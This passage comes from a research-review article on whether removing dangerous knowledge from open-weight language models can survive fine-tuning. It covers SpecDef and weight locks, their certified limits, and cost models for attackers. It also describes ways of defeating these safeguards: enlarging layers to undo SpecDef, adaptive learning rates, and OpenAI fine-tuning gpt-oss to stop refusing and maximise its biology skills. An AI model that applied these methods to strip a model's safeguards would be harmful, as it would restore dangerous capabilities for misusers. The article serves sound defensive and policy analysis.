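steps. Raising $L$ helps only if $G$ doesn't rise with it. In the one-weight example, both equal $c$, so the guaranteed minimum is one step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes the same objection to defences based on curvature: harmful fine-tuning can still reduce the loss quickly if the gradients near the released weights are large. Its proposed defence, BECON, therefore also tries to place the model on a plateau, where harmful gradients are small. A proof based on this idea would have to cover the attacker's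 whole route, including the part after they leave the plateau.

### What SpecDef achieved

In the next table, an attack ends when the model scores above 60% on the harmful task or collapses. Each cell gives the number of steps and the final score, averaged over three runs. All figures are for the lowest learning rate in each experiment.

| Attack | No SpecDef | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 | $\alpha$ = 1 million |
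|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after ELM unlearning, trained on WMDP-bio | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42%, some runs collapsed | 13 steps, 20%, all collapsed | 10 steps, 22%, all collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to comply with harmful requests | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some collapsed | 13 steps, 62%, some collapsed | 10 steps, 4%, all collapsed |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained through a small set of added weights | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67%, some collapsed | 10 steps, 26%, all collapsed | not reported |

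With a large enough multiplier, every attack in the table failed. At $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the attack on the unlearned Llama also failed at the four higher learning rates, which no earlier defence in the same comparison had achieved. The change did little harm to ordinary use. Even with a multiplier of one billion, Llama's scores on general tests moved by at most one point.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, GPT-OSS-20B passed the target after 16 steps on average, compared with 580 for the unmodified model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain that the modification enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training until the steps become long enough to overshoot. This is a practical example of the problem with $G$. They recommend only multipliers high enough to make training collapse, which they find by experiment.

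The low step counts in the right-hand columns come from runs that collapsed, and an attacker could try again with a lower learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues answer that many language models stop learning below a rate of about one millionth, because the updates become too small to have any numerical effect. Their argument depends on this minimum rate, which has been observed in common training set-ups but not proved.

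They also tried three training algorithms that adapt to curvature. The most successful, Muon, reached 60% on WMDP-bio in an average of 140 steps at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, fewer than the 316 it needed without SpecDef. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, every Muon run collapsed.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A hospital that wanted to train the chatbot on its appointment letters would face the same collapse as an attacker training it on medicine.

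### The price of undoing it

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then prove a limit on their own defence. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the protected model. An attacker who knows how the defence works can reduce this value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about $k$ times larger, without changing its outputs. If $M$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 4, the value falls to $10{,}000^{1/4} = 10$. If the attacker can train normally at a value of 10, a defence with $M = 10^8$ requires a model eight times larger, and one with $M = 10^{12}$ requires a model twelve times larger. The developer has to square $M$ just to double the attacker's model.

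They confirmed this pattern on Llama with a single protected layer. Roughly doubling the size of that layer was enough to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and roughly quadrupling it was enough to undo a multiplier of one billion. The enlarged models then passed 60% on WMDP-bio in 130 and 30 steps respectively, compared with 80 for the same model without the protection. An attacker needs more memory and time when every layer is protected. For SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of 10 million took roughly a tenfold enlargement. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

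These amounts are small compared with the compute used in pretraining. If each step took ten times as much compute, the earlier estimate for 66 steps of fine-tuning would rise from about 1/265,000 of the pretraining compute to about 1/26,500.

The limit theorem also gives an amount that suffices, here for the attacker. It therefore sets an upper bound on any minimum cost that could be certified for SpecDef, and attacks that require less may exist. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think this is unlikely because the simple shortcuts they tried made the model numerically unstable. But they concede that SpecDef is not secure against someone who recognises the inserted layers, which they did not try to hide.

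It is less certain how far the limit extends beyond SpecDef. A further theorem shows that, in networks with bounded inputs and well-behaved components, a method must change the weight matrices to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs. All such methods are open to the same attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues extend this conclusion to any method that tries to maximise the attacker's training time. A developer could also try to move the released weights further from any weights with the harmful skill, or surround the released weights with poor solutions that training can't escape. They dismiss these options because pretrained models usually start close to good solutions, earlier attempts to increase the distance failed, and traps are rare and hard to find. Those are reasonable grounds for pessimism, but they don't rule out every defence that works by removing knowledge.

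### Guarantees for particular data and attackers

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), aims to control curvature for a particular kind of data, which the SpecDef paper had suggested as a way to block harmful training without blocking everything else. Rosati and colleagues describe the guarantees in this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions". Such a guarantee covers only data like the developer's sample and attackers who train in the assumed way, so it is narrower than a certificate for every attack on a subject.

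"Finite-sample" means that a developer can examine only some of the possible harmful texts and has to draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 medical passages at random and finds that training on each one is slow. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all such passages are exceptions. This gives limited reassurance because the attacker chooses the training data. In a million passages, up to about 3,000 could be exceptions, and an attacker who finds them can train only on those. The attacker can also use text of a kind the developer never sampled.

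*Gradient Immunity* (2026) presents a defence designed to keep harmful examples from changing the weights at all. The protection can last as long as the defence blocks every harmful example, but it fails when a few start to affect the weights.

### Why a bound on every algorithm is so much harder

A proof about gradient descent can use the known formula that determines the attacker's next step, but a small extension of the attack family can invalidate the result. In the two-weight example, an attacker with a fixed learning rate needed more than 11,500 steps, while one who can change the rate between steps needs only two. The first step, with a rate of 1, sets $y$ to zero and multiplies $x$ by −9,999. The second, with a rate of 0.0001, sets $x$ to zero as well. Real models have far too many directions for this exact method to work, but many common training algorithms adjust their step sizes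 during training.

Other attacks involve no gradient descent on the released weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider model editing, pruning (deleting some of the weights), rounding the weights to lower precision, merging with other models, and distillation, as well as fine-tuning. It reports that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these methods. A minimum number of training steps does not constrain an attacker who prunes the model. A certificate that covers every attack would have to count something all attacks use, such as compute.

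If cost is measured in compute, the minimum for any one released chatbot is almost nothing. Some short program restores the chatbot's medical knowledge by writing out retrained weights stored inside the program. Nobody may know those weights today, but a bound on all algorithms has to include that program. A useful theorem would have to count the compute needed to find the program, or make a statement about releases drawn at random. Cryptographers do the second, since a good cipher uses a random key that the attacker doesn't have. An open-weight release contains no such secret, because the attacker gets every number in the model.

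An attacker can always start from random weights, so a proof that restoring a model's knowledge of medicine takes at least a certain amount of compute would also prove that teaching medicine to a blank model takes at least that much. Current estimates of the compute needed to train from scratch are based on today's methods, and a better method could need less. Mathematicians have struggled for decades to prove strong lower bounds of this kind even for precisely defined problems, and "knows medicine" is much less precisely defined.

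It is easier to prove that two models are about equally easy to attack than to prove a minimum cost for attacking one. Certified data removal, discussed above, covers every algorithm because it proves only this kind of comparison. A similar proof for the random-start baseline would show how to turn any attack on the chatbot that takes few resources into a way of training a blank model that takes equally few. This is difficult because the chatbot has to keep its knowledge of English and biology, which an attacker can use and a blank model lacks.

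### Locks

*Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind SpecDef to Evo-1-8k-base, a model trained on DNA sequences. Developers of such models often leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but anyone can add this knowledge by fine-tuning on public data, which is plentiful. The lock is meant to make that fine-tuning fail.

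The lock held against an attacker who used standard methods. Ordinary fine-tuning under the strong version of the lock left the model worse than before at predicting whether a virus causes disease and which hosts it infects. Training a small set of added weights didn't improve the model either. However, an informed attacker recovered the ability to predict whether a virus causes disease, using more computation. This result matches the limit theorem and comes from a very different kind of model.

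Leaving out the viral genomes kept the knowledge out of Karatzikos and colleagues' model, and their lock only makes the model harder to train. The lock isn't encryption, since it has no key and hides nothing. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes it as making standard fine-tuning less effective while preserving the model's initial behaviour. This could still be valuable for genomic models, which can't judge a user's intent or refuse a request.

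*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes another lock, which makes fine-tuning on any subject take more compute. It shows how the data and compute criteria differ. When training was limited to five million tokens, the smallest locked and unlocked models reached almost the same lowest loss, 2.92 and 2.96, and at the two larger sizes the locked model did slightly better. The lock would slow an attacker who is short of computing time, but one who has few medical texts and enough compute to keep training on them would get about as far as without the lock.

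Rosati, Zeng and colleagues mention two real locks, hardware attestation and functional encryption, as directions for future work. In hardware attestation, a chip proves which software it is running, so a developer could distribute encrypted weights and release the key only to chips whose software runs the chatbot but blocks training. Functional encryption would let a user compute the chatbot's answers from encrypted weights without seeing the decrypted ones.

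These methods could support a much stronger claim about cost because they give the developer a secret key. Guessing a random 128-bit key takes about $10^{38}$ attempts on average, and cryptographers have good reasons, though no unconditional proof, to think that no algorithm does much better against a well-designed cipher. But this is only the cost of breaking the encryption. If the encrypted chatbot still contains medical knowledge, an attacker who steals the key or exploits a flaw in the chip gets all of that knowledge without any training. An attacker could also distil the chatbot into another model without breaking the encryption.

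Encryption of this kind restricts access to a capability without removing it. It also means that the developer hasn't released an open-weight model, since people can run the weights but can't read or modify them.

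## Could any removal claim hold for weights that anyone can download?

Before releasing the chatbot with its medical knowledge removed, the developer can pick an attacker budget, such as 500 training steps, and test how much an attacker could restore with it, but it can't hold attackers to that budget after release. Anyone can download the weights, keep them for years and train them with whatever resources they have. A removal claim for an open-weight model therefore has to allow for attackers who share their results, wait for lower prices and get help from other sources.

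### One success serves everyone

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users run a model without modifying it and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers fine-tune it on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain all of its weights. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

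Once a professional team restores the model's medical capability and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. The developer could claim that restoration was too expensive for the first two groups only if the groups worked separately. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-resourced attacker willing to share the result.

Suppose restoring a model's medical capability costs 50,000 dollars, and ten groups can afford to do it and want to. If any of them publishes its restored version, everyone else gets the capability for free. If each group has a 10% chance of publishing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

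People already share modified models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have had their safeguards deliberately disabled by fine-tuning, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those modifications were cheap, and a group that had spent heavily to restore a model's knowledge of weapons might prefer to keep it secret. Anyone who obtained a shared copy would also still need computers to run it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that using and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits the risk from those models mostly to well-resourced actors.

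### No deadline

An attacker who can't afford to restore the capability today can keep the file and wait, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. If these changes together divide the cost by $r$ every year, a restoration that costs $C_0$ at release comes within a budget $B$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln r}$$

years. Even perfect removal by the strictest baseline, the random start, would erode in this way. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model took $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. At the speed of their own fine-tuning run, this comes to about 60,000 GPU-hours, or 120,000 dollars at the invented price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour. Suppose that restoring the missing biology cost just as much.

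The budget here is 10,000 dollars. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites this figure from a classification of people who might steal model weights, as the most that a single security professional with a few weeks to spare would have. The yearly rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the results depend on them.

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Years until it reaches $10,000 |
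|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 3.6 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $4,400 | 2.3 |
| 10 | $12,000 | $120 | 1.1 |

If the cost of restoring a capability falls threefold each year, doubling the initial cost makes a removal claim hold for only about seven and a half months longer. A newly discovered attack can also shorten that time suddenly. When Rosati and colleagues rescaled the weights of their scrubbed BERT-tiny, recovery took 25 steps instead of 280, a reduction that would take 2.2 years at a threefold yearly fall.

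A relative standard compares the cost of recovering a capability with the baseline cost of training from random weights. Cheaper hardware leaves this ratio unchanged. A better fine-tuning attack lowers only the recovery cost, so a model that met the standard may later fail it. A better way of training from random weights lowers only the baseline, so a model that failed may later pass. The verdict can therefore change years after release, even though the released weights stay the same.

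### Knowledge from outside the weights

An attacker may not need to change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the relevant text was in the prompt, and a search tool can supply such text automatically.

It is less clear how well a model can search for information on a subject that has been removed from its weights. Human experts search their own field more effectively than laypeople do because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models but know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, removing medical knowledge from the weights would still make the chatbot worse at researching a difficult case, though it would probably do little to stop it from looking up a single dose.

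Other open-weight models may have the missing capability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If this lag still holds, a capability that first appears in a closed model will be available in some open-weight model six to twelve months later, unless every developer removes it. Once such a model is available, the best-alternative baseline falls to little more than the cost of making that model stop refusing.

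If the other model is as capable as the chatbot in every respect, an attacker has no reason to restore the chatbot's medical knowledge. An older open-weight model with medical knowledge but poor reasoning is more worrying. An attacker could use it to generate training texts for the chatbot, combining the older model's knowledge with the chatbot's reasoning.

### What higher costs still achieve

Casper and colleagues accept that every safeguard they discuss is imperfect but argue that several together can substantially reduce risk. Even removal that is fairly easy to reverse keeps the capability from people who can't fine-tune a model and don't find a restored copy. It also protects users who might otherwise come across the capability by accident.

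Raising the cost of recovery can also delay attackers. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, a defence that multiplies the recovery cost by $m$ delays when an attacker can afford it by $\ln m / \ln r$ years. For the factor of 20 that separated DETER from plain filtering, the delay is 2.7 years if costs fall threefold a year. This assumes that the attacker couldn't already afford the cheaper attack. In Glarou and Jaggi's small models, the defence raised the computing bill from a fraction of a cent to a few cents, which is too little to delay anyone.

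A delay is valuable only if someone uses the time. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could start screening their orders, or hospitals could prepare for an outbreak. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* includes this kind of preparation in its risk threshold, so the same model could be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. Websites that host models can also make sharing harder by removing copies with the capability restored, although Casper and colleagues note that these sites struggle to identify models that break their rules.

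This defence of higher costs is more convincing for some harms than for others. If harm grows with the number of people involved, as in fraud, stopping most unskilled attackers prevents most of the damage. But deterring thousands of attackers matters less if a single successful one could cause a catastrophe, as with a biological weapon.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI assumed a strong attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of, for example, at least a million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

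At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the assumed attacker's million dollars would buy 500,000 GPU-hours. The heaviest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took 34 GPU-hours. The same budget could also have trained one of those models from random weights about eight times, so even the random-start standard would offer no protection against this attacker for a model of that size.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero without much damage to its other abilities. They then trained it further on biology tasks while it had access to a web browser. The benchmark for danger was the "High" level in OpenAI's own safety policy, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this level.

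The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made almost no difference. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints, neither the model nor o3 completed any of the more realistic exercises on simulated networks. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded software could make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network might give an intruder away.

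OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. This finding is much more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model than the model's refusal rate.

### Why the study makes no removal claim

The OpenAI study estimates the harm that remains possible after an attack. To see how this relates to recovery cost, let $M^*(B)$ be the best score that any attack can reach with budget $B$. The recovery cost for a threshold $p$ is then

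$$C(p) = \min\{B : M^*(B) \ge p\}$$

Measuring removal means finding the smallest budget that reaches a given score, whereas Wallace and colleagues looked for the highest score they could get on a fixed budget. If the fine-tuned model stays below High with a budget of a million dollars, reaching High must cost more than that, provided that they found the best attack. They acknowledge that they may not have. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

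Even a high cost of reaching High wouldn't show that a capability had been removed, because gpt-oss never had one at that level, as far as the tests could show. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved this text, so the halving seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they did not test this.

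Wallace and colleagues also examined how much the release would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the attack. They didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated how capable those models could become and overstated what gpt-oss added. They considered the added risk small, but warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

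The comparison of gpt-oss with its competitors is now out of date. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, matched or beat the best closed models at searching the web with little supervision. A developer releasing a model today would have to repeat the comparison with current competitors. The gpt-oss result also doesn't apply to a more capable model, because fine-tuning builds on what the released model can already do.

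### Which attackers other developers describe

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests in which the developer attacked its own model by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have done more than they reported.

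One of the ten was GLM-4.5 from Z.AI, whose documentation mentioned none of these measures. Z.AI released a later model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously in August 2026. Selected security partners evaluated it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, but it does not state whether the partners ran any on GLM-5.3. A staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still withdraw the model, which it can no longer do once the weights are public.

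Many developers don't say which attackers they are trying to stop. Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The most specific, from the company Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing on an attack. Others use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and three (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) describe no attacker for weapons or hacking. Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that keep their weights private. Most major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published none.

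Zhang recommends specifying six attributes of the attacker before a test begins: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The last two determine, for instance, whether a tester should give a model five attempts at a problem or a hundred. If a developer reports a failed attack without these details, readers can't tell which real attackers would fail.

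### What European rules require

Companies can follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act when their models pose systemic risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must test models with methods, such as fine-tuning, that match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

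For an open-weight model, this principle suggests a demanding test, because the people who might misuse the model include professional teams with unlimited access to its weights. But the requirement, as summarised, depends on which attackers the developer expects. A developer that expects only amateurs could meet it by testing with a much smaller attack than one that expects a team with a million dollars.

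The Code also requires tests by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Companies must name the attackers that their security measures should withstand. This rule is about theft and sabotage, so it matters little for an open-weight model after release, when nobody needs to steal the weights.

Under a different rule, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule comes from the Commission's guidelines, as described in the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The guidelines assume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$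 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others.

A third of the training compute is about 600 times what O'Brien and colleagues used in their heaviest attack and more than 3,000 times what it took to undo the largest DETER model. An attacker could therefore restore a dangerous capability with a modification far below the threshold. This doesn't make the rule a mistake, because it exists to decide who has to take on a provider's duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most people who fine-tune a model should not have to.

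### A claim that outsiders could test

The table gives an example of a testable removal claim for the chatbot. All the numbers are invented. The developer claims that no attack within the table's limits reaches the recovery threshold and that, after the same attacks, the released chatbot scores at most two points higher than one that was never exposed.

| Part of the claim | What the developer commits to |
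|---|---|
| Attack family | Fine-tuning, reparameterisation, pruning, rounding, merging with other open-weight models, and distillation |
| Data | Up to 500 million tokens of public medical text or text written by other open-weight models, but no exam questions |
| Compute | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours for the successful attack, not counting the search for good settings |
| Recovery threshold | 60% on an unpublished medical exam without answer options, taken with and without a search tool |
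| Usefulness condition | The attacked chatbot keeps at least 90% of the released one's score on reasoning and following instructions |
| Baseline | A chatbot of the same design that never studied medicine, put through the same attacks |
| Outside testers | Three teams with the weights, a full description of the defence and three months |
| Expiry date | Six months after release, or earlier if a new kind of attack appears or another open-weight model passes the exam |

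After the weights are released, attackers can share the settings they find, so the search for settings doesn't count. Attackers may also know the defence, so the testers know it too. The developer should report the original chatbot's exam score, which has to be clearly above 60%.

The expiry date accounts for changes that the developer doesn't control. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating tests whenever the training data, training method, model design, tools or form of release changes. For weights that are already public, outside changes such as cheaper computing and new models from competitors matter just as much.

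Anyone can refute this claim with one successful attack, which makes it much more informative than saying that the developer has "removed" medicine. Testing it is expensive but feasible for a large company. If the three teams made 50 attempts in total and each attempt used the full 5,000 GPU-hours, the computing would cost $500,000. Pretraining the never-exposed chatbot may cost far more.

### Would the claim survive release?

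The claim's compute limit corresponds to 10,000 dollars. If a group with 100,000 dollars restores the model's medical capability and publishes the result, the claim remains true as written, but anyone can download a medical chatbot. The developer could raise the limit to a million dollars, in line with the attacker OpenAI assumes, but then each full attempt would cost the testers a million dollars.

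When the claim expires after six months, the developer can test the chatbot again and warn people if the result is bad, but can't take back the copies people have downloaded. A developer who wants restoration to cost at least 10,000 dollars for five years therefore needs a large margin at release. Restoration must initially cost 320,000 dollars if costs halve every year, 2.4 million if they fall threefold a year and a billion if they fall tenfold. All three rates are plausible, so nobody can choose a margin with confidence.

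The search tool may make the claim false before anyone attacks the chatbot, because the chatbot could look up enough medicine to reach the 60% threshold. The developer could exclude search tools and claim only that the weights lack medical knowledge, but few attackers would be without a search tool. It would be better to compare the chatbot's score with that of a person using the same search tool, since only the difference is the chatbot's contribution.

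Requiring that a capability cost as much to restore as to learn from random weights would solve some of these problems and make others worse. For a large model, this cost could exceed the budget of almost anyone willing to share the result, and prices could fall further before an attack became affordable. But no defence for a language model has come close to meeting this standard, and testers couldn't afford to check whether one did. Even for a model as small as O'Brien and colleagues', an attack that used as much compute as the original training would cost about $120,000, and the 40 attempts that *TamperBench* allows would cost $4.8 million.

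A claim based on the never-exposed baseline is more durable. If the developer really left all medical text out of the training data, the chatbot is itself a never-exposed model, so it will never be easier to retrain than the baseline, even if computing gets cheaper or attacks get cleverer. But this is hard to check from outside. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could show what a developer excluded from training, but these currently take far too much computation for large models. The claim can also remain true even when anyone can afford to restore the capability.
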